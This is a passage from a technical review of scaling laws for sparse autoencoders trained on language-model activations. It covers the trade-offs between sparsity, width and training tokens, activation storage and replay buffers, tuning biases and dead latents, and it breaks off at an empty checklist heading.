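Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers reconstruction error more than making the SAE 16 times wider, and it adds very little compute. To match the million-latent SAE with $k = 128$, an SAE with $k = 32$ would need about 76 million latents. If reconstruction error were the only criterion, developers would make their SAEs less sparse. They have to choose $k$ on other grounds, as Anthropic did with its L1 coefficient, and then compare widths at that $k$.

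Sparsity has a similar but weaker effect in the text-embedding SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues. Between $k = 16$ and $k = 64$, the width exponent rises less for both collections of abstracts than it does in the GPT-4 law, where it goes from 0.133 to 0.192.

The joint law conflicts with L(C). With unlimited compute, a developer could train an SAE of any width to convergence, so L(C) should approach the irreducible error for whatever $k$ the runs used. L(C) approaches 0.09, but the joint law gives 0.199 for $k = 32$ and 0.157 even for $k = 512$, the largest value in the plot. At least one of these limits must be wrong. Over a limited range, a slowly falling power law with a small constant looks much like a faster one with a larger constant, so neither constant reliably predicts the lowest error an SAE could reach. Mlodozeniec and Frei found similar ambiguity in fits for language models.

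This disagreement also means that the fitted exponents can't reliably show how the best width grows with compute. Under the parametric law, it grows as $C^{c/a}$, where $c$ is the exponent of $L(C)$ and $a$ is the width exponent. With $c = 0.084$, that gives $C^{0.52}$ if the $L(C)$ runs used $k = 32$, $C^{0.44}$ if they used 64 and $C^{0.38}$ if they used 128, but Gao and colleagues don't state the $k$ for that fit. The calculation also assumes that both fits have the same irreducible error, which they don't. It can't even settle whether width should grow faster than tokens.

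The width exponent also depends on the layer. *The Geometric Wall* tested the same kind of law on 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. At $k = 50$, the exponent was high at the first layers, much lower in the middle, and high again about five-sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181.

The match between the Gemma and GPT-4 exponents is weaker than it looks. The Gemma fits left out an irreducible term because most layers had SAEs of only two widths, while the GPT-4 fit included one. Leaving out this term makes the exponent look smaller. *The Geometric Wall* also fitted three layers of the smaller Gemma model with the term included and found exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, about twice GPT-4's. Some of the Gemma SAEs were also not trained to convergence, which could distort the comparison in either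 direction.

### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, with pretraining compute ranging upwards from about a millionth of GPT-4's. Larger subject models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error. The width exponent was also smaller for larger models, so each doubling of the width reduced the error less.

This increases the compute needed to train SAEs for large models. They need more latents, each latent usually has more weights because the activations have more dimensions, and running the subject model takes more compute per token. The best split of compute between width and data may also change. If a larger subject model lowers the width exponent $a$ and leaves the data exponent $b$ unchanged, then under the parametric law more of a growing budget should go to width. But nobody has published values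 of $b$ for subject models of different sizes, so this shift is a guess.

Model size has a similar effect in open models. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, SAEs with 32k latents and $k = 32$ explained 0.796 of the variance for Qwen3-1.7B but 0.743 for Qwen3-8B, after 1.28 billion training tokens each. The unexplained share was 26% larger for the larger model. But an SAE of the same width, trained on the same number of tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, explained only 0.681. The gap between the two models with about 8 billion parameters was larger than the gap between the two sizes of Qwen3, so a developer can't work out the required width from the parameter count alone.

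### The 16-million-latent SAE

OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, was trained on 40 billion tokens and ended with only 7% of its latents dead. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train it to convergence, so they could not use it as a regular point in the L(N) series. If the earlier extrapolation that convergence would take 111 to 147 billion tokens is about right, the SAE received roughly a third of the tokens it needed.

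Gemma Scope has the same problem. *The Geometric Wall* notes that Gemma Scope's training lengths grow more slowly than its SAE widths, so the widest SAEs are the furthest from convergence. Plotting error against width across such SAEs understates how much width would help if they were all fully trained.

One result from the 16-million-latent run supports training longer than reconstruction alone might justify. Gao and colleagues checked whether any single latent could do each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising text in a particular language. Latents that were good at these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. If a compute-optimal rule had ended the run before then, the SAE would have lacked them. The tasks are a small sample chosen by the researchers, who acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

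Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions shows how much information the SAE lost. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the refitted Chinchilla law, cutting a language model's compute to a tenth raises its reducible loss by about half. An older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero, makes the same SAE look nearly perfect, with 98.2% of the loss recovered. Setting the residual stream to zero harms the predictions so much that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score.

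## Fresh and repeated activations

A longer training run needs either more activations or more passes over the same ones. Activations take up far more space than the text they come from, so SAE developers have a strong reason to reuse them.

### Storing activations

A text token takes 2 bytes on disk. Its activation at one layer of Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 KiB (4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each), which is 4,096 times as much (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Scope*). A training run on 1.28 billion fresh activations from that layer needs 9.54 TiB of storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind saved about 20 PiB of activations to train its SAEs.

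A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B trains so quickly that it needs to read more than 1 GiB of activations per second. Developers also have to shuffle the activations, because those from the same document are highly correlated. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a 100 TB dataset that took days to shuffle with the company's first method.

He et al. avoided most of this storage by generating activations during training and discarding them after use, which let them train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single GPU. But training a second SAE at the same layer requires generating the same activations again. Lieberum et al. estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

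A third option is to generate a smaller set of activations, store it in a buffer and replay it until training ends. The number of distinct activations, $U$, is then smaller than the number of training tokens, $T$, which counts repeats.

### How small the buffer can be

The Llama runs compared in the previous section come from a grid of 96 runs in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. The grid combined each width and training length with eight buffer sizes, from $T/128$ to $T$. The SAE trained on each activation 128 times at the smallest buffer size and once at the largest. All the SAEs used BatchTopK with $k = 32$, which keeps an average of 32 latents per token across a batch.

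Explained variance rose quickly as the buffer grew, then levelled off. With 16k latents and 128 million training tokens, it was 0.580 when the buffer held 1 million activations and 0.639 when every activation was fresh. For each width and run length, the table gives the smallest tested buffer that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance, with the number of passes in brackets.

| Width | 128 million training tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
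|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8 million (16) | 20 million (32) | 20 million (64) |
| 32k | 16 million (8) | 40 million (16) | 40 million (32) |
| 64k | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 80 million (16) |
| 128k | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 160 million (8) |

The storage saving equals the number of passes, so it ranges from 8-fold to 64-fold. For the 16k SAE trained on 1.28 billion tokens, storage falls from 9.54 TiB to 153 GiB. In the longest runs, the required buffer is about 1,250 distinct activations per latent at each width, so it doubles when the width doubles.

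These savings depend on accepting a loss of 0.005. That is more than the 32k SAE gained from doubling its training length from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, and over half of what the 128k SAE gained from the same doubling. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 meant that three of the four widths needed a buffer twice as large at 640 million tokens.

The levelling-off appears to be general, since it also occurred at layers 5 and 25 of Llama, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with both TopK and JumpReLU (which sets latents below a learned threshold to zero). For an SAE with 32k latents and 640 million training tokens, the required buffer was 40 million activations for web text and Python code, and 80 million for mathematical text.

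### Effects on the latents

The latents could get worse even if reconstruction does not. To check for this, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* ran SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, on 24 of the SAEs trained on 640 million tokens. These 24 had 16k, 32k or 64k latents.

- Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description of a latent predicts its activity, stayed high at every buffer size, but came close to their best only at 40 million activations for the narrowest SAE and 160 million for the other two. These are two to four times the sizes chosen by explained variance.
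- Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a given concept. Accuracy hardly changed with buffer size.
- Absorption of general latents by more specific ones did not steadily improve with more distinct data. At 32k and 64k latents, it increased.

None of the measures dropped sharply at the recommended buffer size. This is reasonable evidence that replay does little harm to typical latents, but weaker evidence for rare ones. If a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, a buffer of $U$ activations misses it with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature found once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from a buffer of 20 million. On average, the buffer contains two examples of it, and a 64-pass run repeats each one 64 times. A fresh run of the same length would contain an average of 128 different examples.

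Such a feature contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so we can't tell from the plateau whether the SAE learned it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more activations kept making the learned latents more reproducible after reconstruction had nearly levelled off.

### Compute saved by replay

Replay also reduces the number of times the subject model has to run. With $g$ for the cost of generating one activation and $\kappa n$ for the cost of training the SAE on it, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* gives the ratio of compute without replay to compute with replay as

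$$\frac{T\,(g + \kappa n)}{U g + T \kappa n} .$$

The ratio approaches the storage saving, $T/U$, when generation takes nearly all the compute. The paper didn't measure running times, but the FLOP counts given earlier for Llama's middle layer allow an estimate. For 32k latents, 640 million training tokens and a buffer of 40 million, replay reduces the total compute by a factor of 4.2 with dense training and about 10 with sparse kernels. For 128k latents, 1.28 billion tokens and a buffer of 160 million, the factors are 1.8 and 4.1.

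Replay can also reverse the effect of generation cost on the best width. When every activation is fresh, a wider SAE has the same generation cost per token as a narrow one, which favours width. But if the buffer has to grow in proportion to the width, with $U = \rho n$, the total becomes

$$C = \rho n g + \kappa n T = \kappa n\left(T + \frac{\rho g}{\kappa}\right) .$$

Generation now takes as much compute as training each latent on a fixed number of extra tokens. With $\rho = 1{,}250$, that number is about 180 million for dense training and 1.1 billion with sparse kernels. Each added latent adds this compute however short the run is, so the best SAE is narrower and trains for longer than it would if generation took no compute.

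### The value of a repeated activation

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) developed a formula that converts repeated text tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. With the total number of training tokens held constant, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over its data ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on fresh text. After many more passes, repeated tokens were worth much less. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* adapts the formula to activations.

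Let $R = T/U - 1$ be the number of repeats after the first pass. Assume that the value of another pass decays as $e^{-r/R^*}$, where $r$ is the number of repeats so far and $R^*$ sets how fast the value declines. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives

$$\int_0^R e^{-r/R^*}\,dr = R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right),$$

so the effective number of training tokens is

$$T_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right] .$$

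For a few repeats, $T_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $T$. With endless replay, it approaches $U(1 + R^*)$, and further passes add nothing.

The fitted law for explained variance is then

$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526} .$$

The formula matches the measurements only if $n$ is in thousands of latents and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions of tokens, though the paper doesn't state these units. With 1 million activations replayed to make 128 million training tokens, it then predicts explained variances of 0.580, 0.587 and 0.585 for 16k, 32k and 64k latents, and the measured values were 0.580, 0.587 and 0.586. If $n$ and $T_{\text{eff}}$ were plain counts, the formula would predict about 0.757 for nearly every fresh run, well above any measured value.

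### Wider SAEs tolerate less replay

In these units, $R^*$ is about 24 for an SAE with 16k latents, 17 for 32k, 12 for 64k and 8 for 128k. A fit that used the same value for all widths gave 13.7, close to the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found for language models. But a fit that let $R^*$ fall with width described the data much better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

Take a buffer of 40 million activations replayed to make 640 million training tokens, so $R = 15$. For 32k latents, the formula gives

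$$T_{\text{eff}} = 40\left[1 + 16.7\left(1 - e^{-15/16.7}\right)\right] \approx 436 \text{ million}.$$

The predicted loss in explained variance, compared with a fresh run, is 0.004. For 128k latents, the effective number falls to about 312 million and the predicted loss doubles to 0.008. A small buffer can therefore cancel the benefit of width. With only 1 million distinct activations, the SAE with 64k latents explains slightly less variance than the one with 32k, both in the law's predictions and in the measurements, though the measured difference of 0.001 could be chance.

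Language models show a similar pattern. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that repetition does more harm when the model is larger or the set of unique data is smaller. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that the best number of passes over a fixed amount of unique text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the unique text grew in proportion to the model.

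SAEs still tolerate far more repetition than language models with a similar amount of data per parameter. An SAE with 16k latents on Llama has about 134 million weights, so a buffer of 20 million activations supplies 0.15 distinct activations per weight. By the fitted law, a repeat is still worth on average about a third of a fresh activation after 64 passes. When language models were trained for eight passes over about 0.6 unique tokens per parameter, in Chai and Xiong's smallest budgets, the repeats were worthless or even harmful.

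The effective-count formula can't represent harmful repetition, because $T_{\text{eff}}$ is never smaller than $U$. Chai and Xiong could compare many of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same unique text, and in about a quarter of these cases the repeated run ended with a higher loss. The SAE grid can't test for this at small buffer sizes, since all of its single-pass runs used at least 128 million activations. The formula may also be too simple because $R^*$ in the SAE law depends only on width. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that language models benefit from more passes when the dataset is larger.

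### Predicting runs left out of the fit

Across all 96 runs, the law's typical error was 0.0048 in explained variance. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* also refitted it without some of the runs and predicted those:

- A fit to the shortest and longest runs predicted the 640-million-token runs with a typical error of 0.0031, and placed the start of the plateau within one step of the tested buffer sizes.
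- A fit to the three narrower widths predicted the 128k SAEs well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately in shorter runs, where those SAEs were undertrained.
- For other layers and models, the curve fitted very closely after its levels were adjusted. These runs all had 32k latents, so they can't show whether the width exponent carries over.

The law is therefore fairly reliable for choosing a buffer within the tested range. Its predicted best buffer size matched the measured best in six of the twelve combinations of width and run length, and was one step larger in the other six. The law is harder to use for dividing compute between width and training tokens, because that choice depends on short runs of wide SAEs, where the law fits worst.

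### The optimum that the law implies

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* doesn't work out a compute-optimal split, but its law has the same form as the one for language models when all activations are fresh. The closed-form solution given earlier therefore applies, with $a = 0.486$ and $b = 0.477$:

$$n_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,0.477/0.963} = C^{0.495}, \qquad T_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.505} .$$

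Width and tokens would thus grow at almost the same rate, as parameters and tokens do in Chinchilla. For the SAE compute that trains 32k latents on 640 million tokens, the predicted optimum is about 103,000 latents and 200 million tokens, or roughly 1,900 tokens per latent. Each latent has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights, so this is about 0.24 tokens per parameter. The rule for language models is about 20 tokens per parameter, more than 80 times as many.

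All three pairs of runs with equal compute, compared in the previous section, support a shift towards width:

| Wider SAE | Narrower SAE | Measured advantage of the wider SAE | Advantage from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k, 640 million tokens | 16k, 1.28 billion | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| 64k, 640 million tokens | 32k, 1.28 billion | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 128k, 640 million tokens | 64k, 1.28 billion | 0.008 | 0.007 |

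Similarly, an SAE with 32k latents trained on 128 million tokens explained more of the variance (0.661) than one with 16k latents trained on 1.28 billion tokens (0.653), and it used a fifth of the SAE compute.

The last pair in the table also gives an upper limit on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, without relying on the fitted law. The narrower SAE had about 20,000 tokens per latent, or 2.4 per parameter, and the wider one did better. If the IsoFLOP profile has a single minimum, the best ratio at that budget must be below 2.4.

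But none of these pairs tests the predicted optimum, since even the widest SAE in them had 5,000 tokens per latent. The nearest test is the SAE with 128k latents and 128 million tokens, which had about 1,000 tokens per latent. The law predicts that this SAE would beat the one with 32k latents and 640 million tokens by 0.007, even though the narrower SAE used 25% more compute. As the previous section noted, the wider SAE did worse by 0.007, so the predicted optimum is probably too wide.

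### A direct estimate from the runs

At the true optimum, doubling the width should improve reconstruction about as much as doubling the number of training tokens, since both double the SAE's compute. The published runs allow this comparison without the law. No run used exactly 256 million tokens, so the gains from doubling tokens in the first three rows are bounds calculated from the fivefold increase from 128 million to 640 million. The lower bounds assume that each doubling helps less than the one before.

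| SAE | Tokens per latent | Gain from doubling width | Gain from doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64k, 128 million tokens | 2,000 | 0.008 | at least 0.015 |
| 32k, 128 million tokens | 4,000 | 0.004 | at least 0.008 |
| 16k, 128 million tokens | 8,000 | 0.022 | at most 0.013 |
| 64k, 640 million tokens | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 32k, 640 million tokens | 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

Adding tokens helps most up to 4,000 tokens per latent, and adding width helps most at 8,000 or more. This suggests that the best ratio is roughly 0.5 to 1 token per parameter, which is two to four times the law's value but at most a twentieth of the language-model rule's.

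Two differences between SAEs and language models make a ratio this far below 20 less surprising. A language model predicts one token at a time, while an SAE reconstructs 4,096 numbers for each activation. Also, a latent's weights are trained mainly on the tokens where it is active. With $k = 32$ and 4,000 to 8,000 training tokens per latent, the average latent is active on 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, or 16 to 31 tokens per weight. This range includes 20, but that may be a coincidence, which can't be checked with only one value of $k$ in the grid.

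Storage savings were 8-fold to 16-fold in the runs closest to the estimated optimum for reconstruction per unit of compute. The 32-fold and 64-fold savings all came from runs much longer than that optimum, with at least 40,000 tokens per latent.

### How far to trust the growth rates

The evidence that width and tokens grow at nearly the same rate is weaker than the evidence for the low ratio. The law adds a width term to a data term, so ten times as many fresh tokens should improve every SAE by the same amount, 0.029. In the runs, the SAE with 16k latents improved by 0.014 and the one with 128k by 0.047, so wide SAEs gain much more from longer training than the law predicts.

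The longest runs also suggest a smaller width exponent. At 1.28 billion tokens, successive doublings of the width added 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35 to 0.40 instead of 0.486. With the data exponent unchanged, the best width would grow as $C^{0.54}$ to $C^{0.58}$. That would fit Anthropic's observation that width should grow somewhat faster than training length, whereas under the published fit the two would grow at almost the same rate. Four widths spanning a factor of eight aren't enough to determine which exponent is right.

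Each result in the grid comes from a single training run, and all the runs had the same peak learning rate. At 128 million tokens, going from 32k to 64k latents added 0.004, but going from 64k to 128k added 0.008. Gains normally shrink as width increases, so random variation or uneven tuning probably affected at least one of these SAEs. The direct estimate relies on these short runs and could easily be off by a factor of two.

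## Settings that can bias the comparison

Uneven tuning can distort an IsoFLOP profile, and on a nearly flat profile even a small mismatch can move the minimum a long way.

For example, suppose the best width at some budget is 128k latents, the exponents for width and data are both 0.15, and the best learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose also that a learning rate off by a factor of two adds 1% to the reducible loss, and that this penalty grows with the square of the number of doublings, so a factor of four adds 4%. A developer tunes the learning rate on an SAE with 16k latents and then uses it at every width. The table gives the reducible loss relative to the lowest possible value.

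| Width | Learning rate divided by the best rate for that width | Loss with the best rate | Loss with the 16k rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 1 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 32k | 1.4 | 1.022 | 1.024 |
| 64k | 2 | 1.005 | 1.015 |
| 128k | 2.8 | 1.000 | 1.023 |
| 256k | 4 | 1.005 | 1.045 |
| 512k | 5.7 | 1.022 | 1.084 |

The apparent optimum is 64k latents, half the true one. If the developer had tuned the rate at a million latents instead, the apparent optimum would have been about 256k. With exponents of 0.35, as in language models, tuning at 16k would move the apparent optimum by only about 15%.

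Using the 16k rate at every budget also changes how fast the optimal width appears to grow with compute. It moves each apparent optimum about a third of the way towards 16k on a logarithmic scale, so a true width exponent of 0.5 would look like 0.34.

### Learning rate

After their sweep at a fixed learning rate, Templeton and colleagues varied the rate at the best settings for several compute budgets and found that the best rate fell roughly as a power of compute. For the large runs, they extrapolated this trend and tried a narrow range of rates. They don't describe repeating the search over widths with the better rates, although Anthropic's April 2024 note had warned that tuning everything jointly might change the trends.

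The fixed learning rate may have caused little bias. If the best rate depends only on total compute, the rate is off by the same factor for every run on a profile, and the minimum stays in place. Language models seem to behave this way. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that, at equal compute, the best rate hardly changed with the split between model size and data.

Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which SAE training converges falls with width $n$ as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an SAE 16 times as wide can be trained at only a quarter of the rate. They also found that the best rate for training to convergence is about four times lower than the best rate for L(C). On an IsoFLOP profile, the widest SAEs need a low rate because of their width, and the narrowest may need one because they train for longest and come closest to convergence. The two effects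 may partly cancel, but the published results don't show how much bias remains.

Later studies still often use a single learning rate across SAE sizes. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* used a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ from 16k to 128k latents, although OpenAI's limit falls by a factor of 2.8 over that range. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* used one peak rate from 16k to 524k latents, though a different rule may apply to its training method. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead swept both the learning rate and the sparsity coefficient for each setting.

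### Batch size and gradient clipping

Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens to spread the work over many processors. Batch size affected L(C) substantially, but with suitable optimiser settings, SAEs trained with different batch sizes converged to nearly the same error. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient at each step, also had a substantial effect on L(C) but not on L(N). The GPT-4 SAEs needed it to stay stable at high learning rates.

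Short runs are more sensitive because they stop while the error is still falling, so anything that changes the speed of training changes the final loss. A converged run has had time to make up for a slow start. Suppose a poor setting makes each token worth only a fraction $s$ of a well-used one. The data term then becomes $B(sT)^{-b}$, and the formula for the optimum multiplies the best width by

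$$s^{\,b/(a+b)} .$$

If the exponents for width and training length are equal, halving the speed of training makes the best SAE at a given compute budget 29% narrower. If the slowdown is the same at every budget, the estimates of how fast the best width and training length grow with compute remain correct.

A large batch probably slows some runs more than others. With 131,072 tokens per batch, a run on 128 million tokens makes fewer than 1,000 weight updates, while OpenAI's run on 40 billion tokens made about 305,000. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the short run would make 31,250 updates. Anthropic believes that its more recent batch size of 32,768 is still below the critical batch size, the size beyond which doubling the batch no longer roughly halves the number of updates needed. Below that size, the loss depends mainly on the number of tokens, as IsoFLOP analysis assumes.

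The optimiser can also affect wide and narrow SAEs differently. Nearly everyone uses Adam, according to Sam Stevens's practical notes. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant, $\varepsilon$, so weights barely move if their gradients are no larger than $\varepsilon$. At fixed $k$, the average latent in a wide SAE is active less often, so its average gradient is probably smaller, and too large an $\varepsilon$ would slow wide SAEs more than narrow ones. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments and lowered it further for some of their largest runs.

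### Dead latents

A latent that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't recover without intervention. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. Two remedies produced most of the improvement.

The first is tied initialization, in which each latent's encoder direction starts parallel to its decoder direction. The two can then change independently. To see why this might help, take a latent with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $v$, both of length 1, in an SAE that so far reconstructs nothing. If the latent activates with value $z = e \cdot x$, the squared error changes by

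$$-2z\,(v \cdot x) + z^2 .$$

When $v = e$, the change is $-z^2$, so the latent is useful immediately. When $v$ is an unrelated random direction, $v \cdot x$ averages zero, so the change averages $+z^2$. In that case, training tends to push the latent towards inactivity before it has learned anything.

The second remedy, AuxK, is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a task of their own. Gao and colleagues take the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct the error that the main SAE has left. If $r = x - \hat{x}$ is that error and $\hat{r}$ its reconstruction, the full loss is

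$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|r - \hat{r}\|_2^2 .$$

The auxiliary step gives dead latents gradients that train them to reconstruct what the active latents miss. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if this step uses a ReLU, latents with negative scores still get no gradient. The paper replaces the ReLU with a version that lets a small negative signal through.

Even with these remedies, IsoFLOP profiles can be biased against short runs. In OpenAI's tests, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell, so a short run may stop before many recover. AuxK also starts late. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), for example, no latent counts as dead during the first 10 million activations. That period is 8% of a run on 128 million tokens but less than 1% of a run on 1.28 billion.

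Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet show how much dead latents can affect the measured width:

| Nominal width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | about 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

OpenAI trained its largest SAE with both AuxK and tied initialization. Only 7% of the latents were dead, leaving about 15.6 million live, more than Anthropic's SAE had at twice the nominal width. The two companies used different subject models and sparsity methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AuxK. Anthropic also used tied initialization, and its recipe had left fewer than 1% of latents dead in earlier work, but tied initialization alone was evidently not enough for the larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

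Anthropic's widest SAE has 32 times the nominal width $n$ of its narrowest but only 11.4 times the live width, so live width grows as $n^{0.70}$. If the exponent relating error to live width is 0.15, a fit against nominal width will give about 0.105. With a data exponent of 0.15, the best nominal width then grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.59}$ instead of $C^{0.5}$, while the best live width grows only as $C^{0.41}$.

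Dead latents could explain Anthropic's finding that width should grow "somewhat more quickly" than training length, but Templeton and colleagues don't report what share of latents were dead in the sweep, so this is unconfirmed. A fit on nominal width can still be right for planning runs with the same recipe, because dead latents also take compute, but a recipe with fewer dead latents would have a different optimum.

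Open models show a similar pattern. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with about 19 active latents per token. As the width rose from 4,096 to 16,384 and then 65,536, the share of latents that were live fell from 62% to 41% and then 22%. The error fell from 3.34 at the narrowest width to 2.69 at the widest. A power law through these two points, with no irreducible term, has an exponent of 0.078 for nominal width and 0.125 for the number of live latents.

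The dead share also depends on sparsity and on the subject model, so a recipe that works in one setting can fail in another:

- *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. Without an auxiliary loss, 29% of latents were dead at $k = 64$ but only 4% at $k = 256$. Adding the loss reduced the 29% to 0.4%.
- *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures, with identical settings. Some AlphaFold3 activations have a large constant offset, so latents pointing away from it start out dead.
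- *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found more dead latents in Llama-3.1 8B where the activations effectively occupy fewer dimensions, mainly in attention outputs. Its remedy is to choose starting directions within the subspace that the activations use.

Defining a latent as dead if it doesn't activate within a set number of tokens can overstate the number of dead latents in wide SAEs. With $k = 32$ and 16 million latents, the average latent is active only about 19 times in 10 million tokens. A latent that activates 20 times less often has a 39% chance of not appearing at all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial data, found that many latents counted as dead at low L0 did occasionally activate, but too rarely to be detected in the window used.

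### Sparsity

Losses from SAEs trained with different L1 coefficients aren't comparable, because the coefficient $\lambda$ is part of the loss. In Anthropic's small runs on a residual stream, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 reduced L0 from 82 to 9 and the L1 norm from 30.4 to 12.5, but the penalty in the loss, $\lambda$ times the L1 norm, rose from 61 to 125. Scoring all the SAEs with a single coefficient afterwards would favour the ones trained with that coefficient.

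Using the same sparsity coefficient for every SAE makes their losses comparable but doesn't keep L0 constant. The two SAEs in Anthropic's earlier example had nearly the same loss but differed by 30% in L0, so they would look like neighbouring points on the flat bottom of an IsoFLOP profile.

OpenAI's joint law can be used to roughly estimate the effect of this hidden difference. An SAE with $k = 32$ would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to match the error of an SAE with a million latents and $k = 46$. The law comes from TopK SAEs on GPT-4, so this factor may not hold exactly for Anthropic's SAEs.

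Developers who use a penalty can instead choose a coefficient for each SAE to reach a target L0. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this with Anthropic's 2024 recipe, using the coefficient that gives an L0 closest to 50. An IsoFLOP sweep needs a close match, because a small difference in L0 can change the error more than a large change in width. *Beyond SAEs* accepts SAEs within 15% of the target when comparing methods. By the joint law, raising $k$ by about that much, from 32 to 37, at a million latents lowers the error by about 0.010. Doubling the width from its best value at fixed compute would raise the error by only about 0.002 if both exponents were 0.15.

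A mismatch in sparsity can be much larger. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, a JumpReLU SAE with 32k latents explained 0.763 of the variance, compared with 0.680 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width and training length. But the JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents per token, while the BatchTopK SAE had 32. The 0.083 difference in explained variance is larger than the 0.067 gained by widening BatchTopK SAEs from 16k to 128k latents in the longest runs.

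TopK avoids such mismatches. Anthropic confirmed in a June 2024 note that TopK gave lower error than its L1 SAEs at the same L0, even without AuxK.

### Changes in training recipes

Recipes have changed since the first sweeps, and several of the changes affect how one should run a new sweep.

| | Anthropic, April 2024 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 | *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, 2026 |
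|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ by default | Extrapolated from small runs | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ by default | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Decay | Over the last 20% | None | Over the last 20% | Cosine, after a 10% warmup |
| Sparsity | L1 coefficient rises over the first 5% | Fixed $k$ | Tanh penalty rises over the whole run | $k$ falls from 128 to 32 over the first 10% |
| Measures against dead latents | Tied initialization | Tied initialization, AuxK | Penalty on inactive latents, adjusted starting offsets | Auxiliary loss |

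Anthropic's 2025 penalty gives each latent a gradient whenever it is inactive, even before it counts as dead. The starting offsets make about 10,000 latents active on each activation, and the rising sparsity penalty then reduces that number. AuxK is still used and can be very effective. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), an auxiliary loss brought dead latents on Qwen3-8B to almost zero. In runs of 50 million tokens without it, 61% to 83% of a standard SAE's latents were dead, depending on the layer.

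Schedules also determine how many runs a sweep needs. With a constant learning rate and fixed $k$, a checkpoint halfway through a long run is equivalent to a finished run of half the length, so one run can provide results for several training lengths. The shorter run might still have done better with a different learning rate. Under Anthropic's 2025 recipe, the sparsity penalty is only half its final value at the halfway point and the learning rate has not started to decay, so each training length needs its own run.

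Changing the optimiser could also shift the optimum. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the Muon optimiser sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam on a different kind of autoencoder. If Muon gave ordinary SAEs a fivefold speed-up at every width, the best SAE for the same compute would be about 2.2 times as wide, according to the earlier formula with equal exponents.

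### A checklist for a sweep

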